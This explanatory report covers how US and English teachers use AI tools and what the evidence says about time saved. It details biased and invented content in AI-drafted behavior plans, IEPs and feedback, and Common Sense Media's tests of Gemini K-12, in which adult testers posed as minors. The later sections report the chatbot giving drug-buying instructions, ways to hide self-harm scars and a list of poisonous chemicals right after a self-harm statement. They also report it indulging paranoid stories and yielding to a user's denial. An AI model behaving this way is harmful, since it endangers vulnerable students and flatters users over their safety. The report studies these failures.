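Platform logs contain teachers' actual requests, so unlike surveys they don't rely on teachers to remember and describe what they did. In *Analyzing Human-AI Interactions*, a 2026 brief, Leiva, Ribeiro and colleagues at Stanford studied more than 150,000 messages that about 4,400 teachers typed into SchoolAI, a platform for schools, in October 2024. They used a Google model to sort the messages by purpose and topic, giving it examples that people had labeled and up to ten earlier messages for context.

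Just over half of the messages were requests for the chatbot to produce something, such as a lesson plan or a quiz. Another 31 percent were requests for information or advice, and 15 percent were thoughts or feelings with no request ("I struggle with grammar and vocabulary"). About two in five messages concerned curriculum and content.

When the researchers grouped messages by both purpose and topic, the largest group was requests for information about the subject matter, such as one teacher's question, "What is a cotton broker?" Teachers were using the chatbot to look up facts as well as to draft materials, so hallucinations can reach even the lessons they write themselves. Requests to draft parent emails and other professional documents made up only 6.2 percent of messages.

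Most teachers used the platform lightly. In that month, 42 percent started only one chat and fewer than 2 percent started more than 20. The median chat contained fewer than ten messages from the teacher. Even these figures overstate ordinary use, because the researchers excluded accounts active on only one day.

SchoolAI offered one general assistant and nine specialized ones, but 84 percent of teachers who started more than one chat used only one assistant. The general assistant attracted 74 percent of teachers, and no specialized one attracted more than 12 percent. Chats were generally short, but those for essay grading had a median of ten messages, perhaps because teachers pasted in one student's work after another.

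The heaviest users of another platform, MagicSchool, behaved differently. SCALE Initiative's *How Highly Active K-12 Educators Are Using MagicSchool*, a Stanford analysis from August 2026, covers about 87,000 US educators in the top 5 percent of users. Only about 18 percent of their chats were with the general assistant. Tools for rewriting texts and writing emails were also among the most popular. Elementary teachers used the platform more for student support, communication and administration, while middle and high school teachers used it more for materials, feedback and assessment.

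Some of the contrast probably comes from the products, since MagicSchool has more than 80 ready-made tools. Frequent users may also have learned which ones suit them. But the "heaviest" users did not necessarily visit often. An educator could reach the top 5 percent by visiting on 52 days between May 2023 and November 2025, which averages less than two days a month for someone who had an account throughout.

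Stanford's figures come from two platforms, and the October sample may miss tasks that teachers do at other times of year. *How K-12 Educators Use AI* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) also classified teachers' exchanges with AI. It found that 43.3 percent involved tailoring work to students' needs and 34.2 percent involved other professional responsibilities. These shares are higher than Stanford's, probably in part because one exchange could fall under several headings.

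Teachers seem to prefer using the tools themselves to giving them to students. In an earlier Stanford study of 9,000 teachers who joined SchoolAI in 2024, regular users mostly used tools for their own work rather than chatbots for students, according to Government Technology. RAND's survey similarly found that among teachers who used AI in 2023–24, 64 percent used it only for planning, 11 percent only introduced it to students and 25 percent did both.

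It is less clear how many teachers grade with AI. In TPT's poll, 4 percent cited grading, and in YouGov's, 8 percent used AI to mark work. But 46 percent of the AI users in Teacher Tapp's survey had used it for marking. A teacher who once asked a chatbot for a comment on an essay might say yes to Teacher Tapp's question but not count marking among the things they use AI for.

### Why use rose when it did

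In 2023, ChatGPT was free and needed no programming skill, and teachers were already overworked, yet most of them didn't use it. These conditions alone can't explain why use doubled between 2024 and 2025, though they may have had a delayed effect as teachers saw what their colleagues were doing. The 15 percent of teachers who had used AI only outside their job in 2023–24 had little left to learn. If all of them had started using it for teaching, that would account for about half of the rise to 53 percent that RAND reported.

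The SchoolAI logs are good evidence that teachers need little skill to begin. One teacher typed, "I'm looking for a good lesson on introducing the french revolution", much as they might have asked a colleague. In HMH's survey, reported use rose by 13 points while an index of educators' confidence in their own AI knowledge and skills stayed at 66.0, so teachers apparently didn't need to feel more expert to start. But Illinois teachers who had never used AI in the classroom gave a lack of knowledge and skills as one of their reasons.

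Free access plausibly helped these tools spread, but nobody seems to have isolated its effect. Teachers mentioned ChatGPT to RAND far more often than any other tool. It was free, which is partly why the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds trials in schools, chose to test it, according to Schools Week's *Can ChatGPT help tackle teacher workload?* But ChatGPT could equally be popular because it came first or because it is useful. Teachers also pay for materials they find worthwhile, as the success of TPT suggests.

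That habit of finding their own materials may explain why teachers so readily started using chatbots without going through the school's purchasing process. In 2014–15, according to Kaufman and colleagues, 86 percent of elementary teachers were already using Teachers Pay Teachers at least once a week, and most of what they downloaded had presumably never been through a district review. Wespieser's survey found that general tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot remain more popular in England than specialized ones, which she interprets as partly due to their not needing procurement. Schools also rarely prevented teachers from using AI. Only a small portion of the Illinois non-users said that their school didn't allow it, and in early 2026 just 18 percent of US teachers had received any formal guidance on it.

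Software companies have also added AI to products that schools already own. Langreo names Canva, Google, Kahoot!, Khan Academy and Microsoft, and quotes Waymond Jackson, president of the education nonprofit Ed Farm, as saying that "teachers don't have to go looking for it". In England, four in five teachers use Microsoft's Outlook and more than one in five use Gmail, so most schools have some AI in their existing systems, whether or not anyone planned it. This explanation fits the timing better than price does, because these additions multiplied after 2023. But no survey separates teachers who started using AI because it appeared in their software from those who would have sought it out anyway. Some teachers may also be using AI without noticing, which would make survey estimates too low.

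Training also became more common over this period, which may help explain the spread. The share of teachers with at least one training session on AI rose from 29 percent in early 2024 to 50 percent in fall 2025, and experts whom Langreo interviewed put training first among the causes. Training probably led more teachers to use AI, but districts probably also arranged training because teachers had started using it. District leaders whom Diliberti and colleagues interviewed in the winter of 2023–24 were focusing more on getting teachers to use AI than on writing rules for students, mainly because they thought it could make teachers' jobs easier.

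AI companies now provide some of the training. The National Academy for AI Instruction, a partnership between the American Federation of Teachers (a teachers' union) and major AI developers, aims to train 400,000 teachers, roughly one in eight of the little over three million who work in US public schools. *Educators Feel Confident They Can Teach About AI. What Do Parents Think?* (Vilcarino, 2026) shows its first session, in New York City on March 18, 2026. The developers have a commercial interest in teachers knowing their products. But the academy can't have caused the jump in use, because the jump was over before the first session.

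Companies also market AI products to teachers. Besides the free AI Studio, Google offers an education version of its chatbot, Gemini for Education, and Anthropic offers Claude for Education. These products make AI easier to use for teachers who want it, but it is hard to tell how many would not have used AI otherwise, because free general chatbots were already available.

Workload is probably one reason teachers took up AI, though the evidence is a correlation. In TPT's poll, 60 percent of respondents described their stress as high or critical, and those reporting high stress were more likely to use AI. A California elementary teacher, who had just taken on a new subject at a school without a clear curriculum, said, "I prefer human work, but it's impossible to stay afloat without some help." Stressed teachers might also differ from others in ways that affect AI use, such as teaching more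 subjects. Teachers were already stressed in 2023, so workload better explains why they wanted help than when they turned to AI.

Lower prices and easier tools may not persuade many of the teachers who don't yet use AI. In EdWeek's 2025 survey, 21 percent had never used it and didn't plan to. Among English teachers who had never used it, 56 percent were worried about reliability and 46 percent about cheating and plagiarism, while 35 percent expected that checking the output would use up any time saved, which is the tools' main selling point. Only 19 percent lacked confidence in learning how to use AI. In Illinois the most common reason for not using it, at 44 percent, was that AI shouldn't be used in education at all. These objections help to explain why growth stopped at around six in ten US teachers even as companies kept making the tools easier to get.

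### How much time the tools save

Teachers who use AI at least weekly say they save an average of 5.9 hours a week (Walton Family Foundation, 2025). This is the best-known figure for time saved, and the foundation, which sponsored the Gallup survey behind it, calls the saving an "AI dividend" worth six weeks a year. Only 32 percent of teachers use AI every week, so if the others saved nothing, the average for all teachers would be about 1.9 hours a week.

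The estimate of time saved is rough even for weekly users, because teachers have to guess how long a task would have taken without AI. They may compare a worksheet made in five minutes with one that would have taken an hour, when without AI they would have reused last year's. The people who save the most time are also the most likely to become weekly users, so new users may not save as much. Brenan's later figure is more modest. Of the 59 percent of educators who used AI, 64 percent said it left them more time for the work they value most, or about 38 percent of all educators.

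A trial can give better evidence, because it compares similar teachers with and without the tool. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial run for the Education Endowment Foundation with 259 science teachers in 68 English secondary schools. The researchers randomly assigned whole schools, so that teachers in the same science department would be in the same group. In 34 of the schools, 129 teachers used ChatGPT, with an online guide to using it well, to prepare lessons for students aged 11 to 13. The other teachers prepared theirs without generative AI. After ten weeks in summer 2024, the ChatGPT group was spending 31 percent less time on planning, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Teachers using ChatGPT alongside a guide to support them to use it*.

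This is strong evidence that ChatGPT can save planning time, at least in one subject and for one age group. The trial tested ChatGPT and the guide together, so teachers without a guide might save less time. But models have improved since 2024, so the savings might now be larger.

A 31 percent cut in planning time is also much smaller than a saving of 5.9 hours a week. A teacher who spends two hours a week planning lessons for those classes would save 37 minutes. To save 5.9 hours at the same rate, a teacher would need 19 hours a week of work that AI speeds up equally well. Weekly users in the Gallup survey also used AI for tasks other than planning, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but the self-reported figure looks too high to rely on.

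Time saved on a task doesn't necessarily shorten the working week. In YouGov's UK survey, 35 percent of teachers said they were working fewer hours because of AI, and 55 percent said they were working the same hours. TechRadar concludes that teachers spend the saved time on other work. That could still be worthwhile if they use it to help a struggling student, but AI probably won't fix an excessive workload.

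Teachers can also save time by lowering their standards. A high school mathematics teacher told RAND that solving every problem in an AI-written quiz to correct the errors was "still faster than creating a test entirely on my own". Skipping that check would have saved more time but left the errors in place. A figure for time saved therefore means little without a measure of how the teaching changed, and such measures are scarce. According to the trade publication K-12 Dive, Stanford researchers reviewed more than 1,100 papers on AI in schools and found only 20 that evaluated its effects on students or teachers.

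In a newer trial, described in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth gave some teachers in a chain of Turkish private schools an AI assistant tailored to the national curriculum. The trial involved 193 teachers over ten weeks in spring 2025, according to Barshay (2026) in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*. Teachers who had the assistant used it mostly for lecture notes, assignments and exams, and their students became slightly less motivated than those in the control group.

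Teachers in the control group could use other AI tools, so the study tested the effect of offering one particular assistant rather than the effect of using AI at all. The researchers didn't observe lessons or examine the materials. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treated the output as a first draft while weaker ones used it unchanged. If he is right, some of the teachers who saved the most time were those whose students most needed that time spent on their lessons.

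## Errors and bias in the documents teachers generate

A teacher who uses a draft unchanged passes its mistakes on to the class or into a student's file. Suppose a teacher asks for a behavior plan for "a fourth grader who struggles with reading and gets aggressive". The request contains three facts, but the plan may run to a page or more. The model generates the rest by predicting likely text, so it produces whatever usually appears in plans for children described that way. Some of this will suit the child and some won't, but all of it will be fluent and professional, so the model's additions will look no different from the teacher's facts. For most classroom documents, nobody but the teacher checks the draft.

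Errors enter these documents in different ways. Wrong facts and lopsided accounts of history come mostly from the model's training, while invented details about a student appear when the model fills gaps in the teacher's request. A single word in the request, such as the student's name, can bias a recommendation. A teacher will probably catch a wrong date but is less likely to notice an omission, and it is almost impossible to notice that another child would have received a better plan.

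### Lessons that look finished

Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants Need Better Safety Measures* (2025) reports tests of four products: MagicSchool, Curipod, Khanmigo's Teacher Assistant and Gemini in Google Classroom. The overall rating was "moderate" risk, the middle of five levels that run from minimal to unacceptable and reflect both the likelihood of harm and its consequences. Common Sense Media thinks the tools can help with discussion questions or several versions of an assignment, but it advises teachers not to generate IEPs, behavior plans or progress reports with them.

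Some of the failures were obvious. *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025) reports that when testers asked MagicSchool for a picture of a "thug", it produced religious images of Jesus. The tools also presented misinformation as fact and sanitized historical events.

A one-sided lesson is harder to catch than a false one because every sentence in it can be true. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* of Gemini K–12, the version of Google's chatbot for schools, gives two examples from January 2026. A lesson on the California missions mainly took the Spanish colonizers' view and paid too little attention to Indigenous people. When a tester asked for fifth-grade fraction problems with an African context, Gemini set all of them in villages. Any one of these problems would be fine alone, so a teacher checking the arithmetic could easily miss the bias in the set.

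A lesson can also be accurate but too easy. Robbie Torney, who directs AI programs at Common Sense Media, told Prothero about tools that rewrite a text at a lower reading level. A new teacher might give a struggling reader the easier version all year. Each passage would look fine when the teacher checked it, but the student would never practice on grade-level text.

Liu (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans*, found a similar weakness in plans from newer models. He generated 15 plans for a high school physics lesson on the electromagnetic spectrum, using three styles of prompt with each of five models (Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5). In all of them, the learning objectives clustered at "remember" and "understand", the bottom two levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a common ranking of how much thinking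 a task demands. The best results came from prompts that included a checklist of physics concepts, curriculum standards and more demanding objectives, so the models could produce higher-level plans, but only when the prompt asked for them.

Liu's study covered one topic and used software to score the plans, so it can't show whether students would have learned less from them. Undemanding objectives might help explain the small loss of motivation in the Turkish trial, but that is a guess.

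### The same behavior plan under different names

The most serious finding of the August 2025 assessment concerned behavior intervention plans, which set out how staff should respond when a student is disruptive or aggressive. The testers wrote one request about a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* reports that they ran it 50 times with names Americans tend to associate with white people and 50 times with names they associate with Black people, split evenly between male and female names. The testers used MagicSchool's tool for behavior suggestions and a Google Classroom shortcut that prompted Gemini to "generate behavior intervention strategies".

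Overall, the plans were more punitive for students with Black-coded names and more supportive for students with white-coded names. Gemini's plan for Annie included "consistent non-escalating responses" and "consistent positive reinforcement". Its plan for Lakeesha included "immediate" responses to aggression and positive reinforcement for "desired behaviors". Its plan for Kareem included defining expectations clearly and teaching replacement behaviors, but nothing on positive reinforcement or how to respond to aggression. Coffey (2025) adds in *More Schools Are Considering Education-Focused AI Tools* that students with Black-coded names got shorter and less helpful answers.

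Google turned off the shortcut while it did more testing. Google and MagicSchool both said they could not replicate the result. MagicSchool, whose website promoted its assistant as "an unbiased tool", said it already warned users about bias and told them not to enter students' names. It also said it was working with Common Sense Media to detect bias better.

It is hard to interpret the companies' failure to replicate the result without knowing how many plans they generated and which version of the model they used. The examples of Annie, Lakeesha and Kareem show what kind of difference the testers found but not how large it was. The test is a good reason to distrust these tools for behavior plans, but a school can't use it to predict how much worse a particular student's plan would be.

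A teacher could not have found this difference in ordinary use. Torney read the plans for Black-coded names one at a time and thought they were "pretty good". He noticed the pattern only when he compared the full samples.

For example, suppose a tool recommends positive reinforcement in 80 percent of plans for white-coded names and 60 percent of plans for Black-coded names. If Kareem's plan leaves it out, his teacher learns very little about whether the tool is biased, because one in five plans for white-coded names leaves it out too. Comparing five plans of each kind wouldn't be enough either, because more than a third of the time the plans for Black-coded names would include the recommendation at least as often as the others, purely by chance. With 50 of each, that would happen less than 2 percent of the time.

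Teachers also never see such a clean comparison, because their students differ and different plans seem natural. A suspicious teacher could resubmit the same request with the student's name changed, but these tools often give different answers to identical requests, so a single test would be weak evidence of bias.

Khanmigo had shown a similar pattern a year earlier. For *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy (2026) used its IEP Assistant in July 2024 to generate plans for a third grader who was "struggling in class" in math and "good at sports". He changed only the student's race and added a few blank spaces to the request, which were enough to make the tool produce a different plan. After he discarded duplicates and a few plans for the wrong grade and subject, 69 plans remained.

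| Recommendation | Black student (25 plans) | Hispanic student (23 plans) | White student (21 plans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-group or one-to-one teaching by a teacher | 28% | 43% | 81% |
| Tutoring by someone else | 4% | 0% | 29% |
| Timers to keep the student on task | 48% | 4% | 10% |
| Consistent routines | 60% | 30% | 5% |
| Short-term behavior goals | 68% | 61% | 24% |

Most of the plans for the white student offered extra teaching, the most expensive kind of help. The plans for the Black student focused more on behavior, although the request did not mention bad behavior.

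Hardy deliberately wrote a poor request, entering the student's race in the disability box and naming no disability, which a real teacher would be unlikely to do. The 69 plans were also variations on only three requests, so they are weaker evidence than independent plans would be. Still, the gap between 28 and 81 percent is hard to dismiss.

Between 57 and 86 percent of these plans, depending on the student's race, also recommended training for school staff, which doesn't belong in a child's IEP. An experienced special education teacher would probably notice that mistake and delete it but, with no other plans to compare, leave the biased recommendations in.

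### Feedback and grades

Teachers can remove one source of bias by leaving out the student's name, which rarely helps a model write a better plan. Other details are harder to leave out. In the teacher requests that *How K-12 Educators Use AI* analyzed, teachers often described students as below grade level, gifted, learning English or in special education, presumably so that the output would fit those students.

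Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, tested how labels describing a student affect AI feedback on writing. They gave 600 eighth-grade persuasive essays to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama 3 models and asked for comments that would help the student revise. They then repeated the request with one added sentence, such as "The student has a learning disability designation", and looked for words that became more or less common in the feedback.

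When AI models commented on the same essay, students labeled as English learners got more comments on spelling, verbs and capital letters and fewer on argument and evidence. Students labeled as having a learning disability were advised to write shorter, simpler sentences. Those labeled as Black received more praise and less criticism, and the word "powerful" appeared only in comments on their writing. Hispanic students got corrections to their English much like those for English learners, although the request hadn't mentioned their language. Students described as below standard got curt corrections, while high achievers got suggestions that began with "consider".

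The essays were identical, so the label alone changed the feedback. Some of the difference may be good teaching, since a student who is learning English may well want help with verbs. But the verb corrections replaced advice on the argument, which the student needed just as much. A teacher might approve of each comment and never learn what the model had left out.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Words typical of feedback for English learners rose from 4.9 percent of the counted words to about 8.7 percent when the label was present. But Tan and colleagues had picked those words because they were more common in that feedback, so some increase was inevitable. Names alone had a smaller and less consistent effect than explicit labels. The models were also old when the study appeared, and newer ones may behave differently. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*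 (2025) similarly found that feedback on texts with female cues was more personal and emotional but also more directive, while feedback for male students emphasized technical skill.

A more basic problem with grades is whether the model marks correctly at all. Hardy combined 890 results from eight studies in which language models marked children's answers to the same ten science and reading questions. He measured agreement with human markers using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 when the two sets of marks are identical and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. It counts a two-mark disagreement four times as heavily as a one-mark one. A model that gave every answer the most common mark would often be right but would score 0.

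The questions that people found easiest to mark were sometimes the hardest for models. One asked children to name a character trait of a girl called Rose, based on her conversations in a story, and to support it with a detail. Human markers agreed almost perfectly, at 0.97, while GPT-4 reached only about 0.50. Many children had written that Rose was "frustrated" or "helping", which are a feeling and an action rather than lasting traits. Models often missed this distinction, even when Hardy gave them the whole story and more detailed instructions.

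These results probably understate what current models can do. The newest OpenAI model among them is GPT-4.1 mini, and 360 of the 890 results come from one study that included models as old as GPT-3.5. But better models haven't necessarily solved the problem. In January 2026, Common Sense Media found that Gemini K–12 confidently assigned grades that didn't match the teacher's rubric or grade-level expectations.

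A student's race may also affect the grade. In May 2024, Hardy asked ChatGPT to mark a third grader's story about an astronaut for spelling, punctuation and grammar. It gave the story 1 out of 2 when the prompt described the student as white and 0 when it described the student as Black. Hardy ran each version only once, and ChatGPT's answers vary between runs, so the gap could have been chance. The review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes a study by the education researcher Melissa Warr, who found that ChatGPT 3.5 changed its scores for identical writing according to the student's race, family income and type of school. Warr's finding supports Hardy's example, but it comes from an even older model.

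The teacher's review is weakest in grading, because checking a grade requires reading the student's work and deciding what it deserves, which is most of the labor the tool was meant to save. Comments are somewhat easier to check because they point to particular sentences, but spotting a missing comment still takes a full reading. A sensible approach is to read the work and settle on a grade before looking at the model's output.

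### Legal documents about a student

An IEP contains goals for the year and the help a school must provide, so a mistake in one can deprive a child of that help. In a 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 57 percent of special education teachers had used AI on IEPs or similar disability plans in 2024–25, up from 39 percent the year before. Blad (2025) reports in *Teachers Are Using AI to Help Write IEPs. Advocates Have Concerns* that 15 percent had used it to write such plans in full, up from 8 percent. Others used it to spot trends in a student's progress or to choose accommodations. The survey included only 275 special education teachers, so these figures could be off by several points.

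AI tools can invent details about a student when a request is short. For Foo Law Lab's *Schools Using AI Large Language Models to Meet Special Needs of Students* (2025), Georgetown University students tried the public demonstrations of two IEP generators, MagicSchool and Playground IEP. When a request left out necessary information, Playground sometimes made it up, with phrases such as "Let's assume the grade level is 5th grade". It named one anonymous student Jordan. When the only information entered was that a student had autism, MagicSchool produced a plan that included problems with social communication, noise or other sensations, and changes of routine, which are common in autism but may not all apply to a particular child.

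The same request never produced the same plan twice. For a ten-year-old Jewish student with ADHD, one Playground plan included a quiet space for prayer, and another called for the child to attend a monthly cultural and religious discussion group. MagicSchool listed technology and science as strengths for a boy with autism but not for a girl whose description was otherwise identical, though neither description mentioned any interests.

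Most of the plans also set the same target of performing a skill correctly 80 percent of the time, which may be reasonable for reading common words but dangerous for crossing a road. But teachers' plans were already repetitive before AI. The software many teachers used offered menus of ready-made goals, and Olivia Coleman, a special education researcher at the University of Central Florida, told Blad that in a collection of 1,100 older IEPs, she can often tell which plans came from the same teacher by their repeated wording. It would be unfair to compare AI drafts with an ideal plan that few overworked teachers ever had time to write.

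ChatGPT did well when researchers gave it better information. Coleman and Danielle Waterfield of the University of Virginia asked experienced special education teachers to write goals from a student's profile, first on their own and then with ChatGPT. They found no statistically significant difference in quality on six measures, including clarity and measurability, according to Edutopia's *Staying Human While Using AI for IEPs* (2026). In a 2024 trial summarized in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), Rakap randomly assigned 22 novice special education teachers to work with or without ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group wrote higher-rated goals for children with autism and worked faster.

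These findings are consistent with the Georgetown tests because the two concern different steps. Coleman and Waterfield's teachers had a profile of the student's disability, past performance and needs, so the model mainly had to turn it into a well-formed goal. The Georgetown students gave the tools a few words, and the model supplied the rest. Raters can also tell whether a goal is clear and measurable without knowing whether it is right for a real child. The studies are good evidence that ChatGPT can help teachers word IEP goals, but not that it should decide what the goals are.

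In the January 2026 tests, Common Sense Media got Gemini K–12 to draft other documents besides IEPs. These included notices removing a student from school, ordering someone to stay away, and moving a student from a public school to a non-public one. Gemini also drafted a "manifestation determination", the formal decision on whether a student's misbehavior resulted from a disability. Many of the drafts had significant errors of fact or policy, and Gemini gave no warning when it lacked the information it needed.

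A removal notice should record what happened and why the school decided to act. If the model supplies plausible reasons, the family receives an explanation that nobody at the school had in mind. A better model would write a more convincing notice but would still lack the facts. It could, however, improve the notice by prompting the teacher for the missing facts instead of filling them in.

The legal risk is hard to measure. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that AI-written IEPs could violate the federal law on educating students with disabilities, according to K-12 Dive. NPR's *Overworked and understaffed* (2026) reports the argument of Ariana Aboulafia, lead author of the center's report, that a tool built on patterns is "to a certain extent, inherently incompatible" with a legal duty to treat each child individually. Her argument seems right about a plan generated from a diagnosis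 and a grade level, but it is less convincing when a teacher who knows the child supplies pages of observations, because the individual detail then comes from the teacher. Parents may be less worried than the lawyers, since 64 percent of the 336 parents in the survey whose children had IEPs thought it was a good idea for teachers to use AI in developing them.

### When a teacher's review works

These tools are most useful when an experienced teacher adapts good material, for example by rewriting a tested fractions lesson for three groups. The model has fewer gaps to fill because the lesson already sets out what to teach and in what order, and the teacher can check the new version against the original. "The [AI] model is not as good as the curriculum you're teaching from," Torney told Coffey, but he would still want to use the tools if he were teaching.

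The same approach can work for IEPs. Casey Celeste, a special education teacher, types everything she knows about a child into ChatGPT, except the child's name, and asks it to organize her notes and draft goals. She told Edutopia that a solid IEP used to take four to six hours and now takes less than half as long. *How AI Tools Halved This District's IEP Prep Time* (Peetz Stephens, 2026) reports a similar saving across a district, along with experts' calls for training and privacy protections. Mary Acebu, a California teacher with ten years' experience, built chatbots on a tool her district had approved and loaded them with state standards. She told NPR that she double-checks everything they produce.

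Acebu is also her district's teacher of the year and has a doctorate in instructional technology. Most teachers will have less practice at finding faults in a draft, and beginners, who worry Common Sense Media most, will have the least. Yet the novices in Rakap's trial wrote better goals with ChatGPT. A new teacher may get a better-worded document but be less able to tell whether it suits the child, which is a good reason for an experienced colleague to read it too.

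Even experts can review generated documents badly, because people tend to trust automated suggestions more than they should (automation bias), and a polished document encourages this. Common Sense Media also criticizes platforms that let teachers send generated material to a class without reviewing it. Foo Law Lab suggests that IEP tools should produce bulleted outlines instead of finished prose, so that a specialist has to consider each point and write it up. This would save less time but make it much harder to approve a plan without thinking about it.

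Coleman and Waterfield recommend that teachers tell parents and the rest of the IEP team which parts AI generated and keep a record of their edits. People who know the child could then question a detail the teacher had missed, but they couldn't detect a bias that appears only across many students. To find that kind of bias, a district or company has to run the same request many times under different names, as Common Sense Media did. It should repeat the test whenever the model changes.

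## When students talk to a classroom chatbot

Students see a chatbot's replies before anyone else can check them, whereas a colleague can read a behavior plan before it goes into a student's file. Checking the replies afterwards is also difficult. If 30 students each send ten messages in a lesson, a teacher who spends 20 seconds on each of the 300 replies will need 100 minutes to read them.

Students can also stay in a conversation for much longer than a teacher drafting a quiz would, and they can change the subject. A chat that begins with the causes of the First World War may move on to a quarrel with a friend. As the chat grows, the teacher's instructions become a smaller share of the text the model processes.

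Common Sense Media tested such conversations for its January 2026 assessment of Google's Gemini K–12. It rated the overall risk as high, the second-worst of five levels. Five months earlier, it had rated the risk of the teacher assistants one level lower.

### How the testers worked

School administrators decide which groups of students can use Gemini K–12. They can mark a group as under 18, which turns on some content filters. Otherwise, the testers found that the product behaved much like the consumer version of Gemini, with extra features for complying with privacy law. Common Sense Media's *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) had already rated the consumer versions for children and teenagers as high risk.

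Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes the organization's current procedure, and the January assessment seems to have followed the same general approach. Adult researchers play young people, some curious, some vulnerable and some provocative. Where they can, they use a child's or teenager's account with the protections for that age switched on. Some tests are a single question and others are a long exchange. Because a model's replies vary, the researchers often run the same prompt several times. They show the company their findings before publication and consider factual corrections, but the company has no say over the rating.

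Good results in one area can't cancel out a dangerous failure in another, because the overall rating isn't an average. On the published scale, a "severe" harm counts as high risk even when it is unlikely. Gemini K–12 could therefore be rated low risk for its use of data and still be rated high risk overall. The overall rating reflects the worst things the testers found, not how often students run into them.

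### The same answers from kindergarten to twelfth grade

Gemini's under-18 setting covers everyone from five-year-olds to high school seniors, and the testers found that it gave them all the same answers. On average, the answers were at an 11th-grade reading level, which suits students of 16 or 17. They were also as long as answers for adults and assumed an adult's background knowledge. A nine-year-old who asks why the seasons change may get an answer that is correct and harmless but no use to them.

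Some answers were unsuitable at any reading level. Gemini sometimes refused questions about sex and sometimes answered them in detail. It gave instructions for buying drugs through social media. When testers complained about periods, it suggested a hysterectomy. It also named brain tumors as a possible cause of early puberty. They are a rare cause, but a ten-year-old reading the answer alone has no way to know that.

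Common Sense Media sees a conflict between privacy and suitability, because Gemini would need students' ages to adjust its answers. The conflict looks fairly easy to reduce. Schools already have each student's grade level, and their software could pass a grade band to the model without a name. A teacher can also write "use fourth-grade vocabulary" into a customized version of Gemini. Neither step would guarantee a suitable answer, since models don't always follow instructions.

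### Warning signs in longer conversations

The testers tried 13 mental health topics, including anxiety, eating disorders, psychosis and suicide. Gemini could recognize some clear signs of a crisis in a short chat, but it did worse when the signs appeared one at a time, mixed in with other things. In one long conversation, a tester playing a student mentioned seeing and hearing things that weren't there and, separately, receiving secret messages through the media, but Gemini didn't connect these signs. In other tests it went along with a paranoid story and helped the "student" make plans based on it.

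Each of these remarks might have an innocent explanation, which is partly why they are hard to catch. A school counselor would notice that a student had made several of them and might remember how the student seemed last month. The chatbot may have only the current conversation, and it tends to respond mainly to the latest message.

Even when Gemini did identify a problem, a student could get it to drop the subject by denying that anything was wrong. It correctly identified a pattern that looked like delusions, but stopped raising it as soon as the tester typed "there's nothing wrong with me." People with psychosis often don't realize that they are ill, so a student who really was having delusions might well type the same thing. Models tend to agree with their users, which can be dangerous in a conversation like this.

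The testers also found that Gemini described symptoms of ADHD as "trusting your gut" or a "superpower". This seems less serious, because a chatbot shouldn't diagnose anyone and some people with ADHD talk about it this way, but the reply could still have suggested speaking to an adult.

In many tests, Gemini gave a warning and then undermined it with instructions. It warned against staying up all night, then explained how to use caffeine to do it. It warned about self-harm, then described ways to hide scars. Some cases are debatable. Common Sense Media objects to the "protective" steps Gemini offered for meeting a stranger from the internet, but a health teacher might give similar advice to a teenager who was determined to go. The teacher, however, would know the student's age and could tell someone.

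Gemini's response in another test is much harder to defend. A tester with an under-18 account typed a statement about self-harm, and Gemini responded appropriately, but in the very next exchange it provided a detailed list of poisonous household chemicals. A parent childproofing a kitchen might reasonably ask for such a list, but here the self-harm statement was a reason to withhold it. That statement came only one message earlier, so the length of the conversation can't explain the failure.

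Administrators can't turn off conversations about mental health without turning off Gemini. Common Sense Media argues that there is no educational reason to allow these conversations, because schools employ counselors. That argument is weaker at night, when counselors are off work and a student may feel there is nobody else to ask. But the organization also found it unclear whether Gemini would alert anyone at the school, so a student who confides in it may still not reach a person.

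Gemini ends conversations that it identifies as unsafe, and the student then has to start a new one. The testers considered this a good feature because the chatbot's safeguards weakened as conversations grew longer. But the new chat may not contain the earlier signs that something was wrong.

The assessment also found that Gemini consistently told students it was a computer and not a friend. It refused romantic and sexual role-play and challenged openly stereotyped statements. It was generally accurate on mathematics and basic science, so a student who asks about fractions will probably get a correct but wordy answer. Common Sense Media also thought Gemini's privacy protections should be the minimum for any AI product in schools.

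### What adult testers can and cannot show

These tests show that a product with its under-18 settings on can give dangerous replies, but not how often real students receive them. The published assessment consists mostly of examples and gives no failure rates for the mental health tests. The testers were looking for failures, while most students probably spend most of their time on schoolwork, so failures would be rarer in class than in the tests. But Gemini did best when the signs of a disorder were clear, and adults who know the symptoms may describe them more clearly than a frightened 12-year-old would.

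The same organization tested the AI features in Google's search engine by running 2,600 searches while posing as an 11-year-old or a 15-year-old (Klein, 2026, *Scathing Analysis Concludes Google Search’s AI Tools Are Bad for Kids*). In a related objection, a Google spokesman called the queries "ambiguous and contrived", and the company said it couldn't replicate many of the results. It also argued that assuming a user was in crisis could itself do harm.

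Google's defense is reasonable for a single search, since "I hear the shadows talking to me" could be a line from a song. It is weaker when a user has typed several such things in one conversation, as in the Gemini tests. It is also weak for the search "I don't want to be a burden to my family", which led testers to two forums where people discussed suicide. A more cautious result would have barely inconvenienced an ordinary user.

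Even a low failure rate can matter in a large school system. Suppose 20,000 students use a chatbot and 1 percent of them, or 200, tell it about a serious crisis during the year. Common Sense Media currently expects a product to detect at least 95 percent of clear crisis disclosures. A chatbot that just met this standard would miss ten of the 200 students. The 1 percent is invented, and tests by adults can't provide the real figure.

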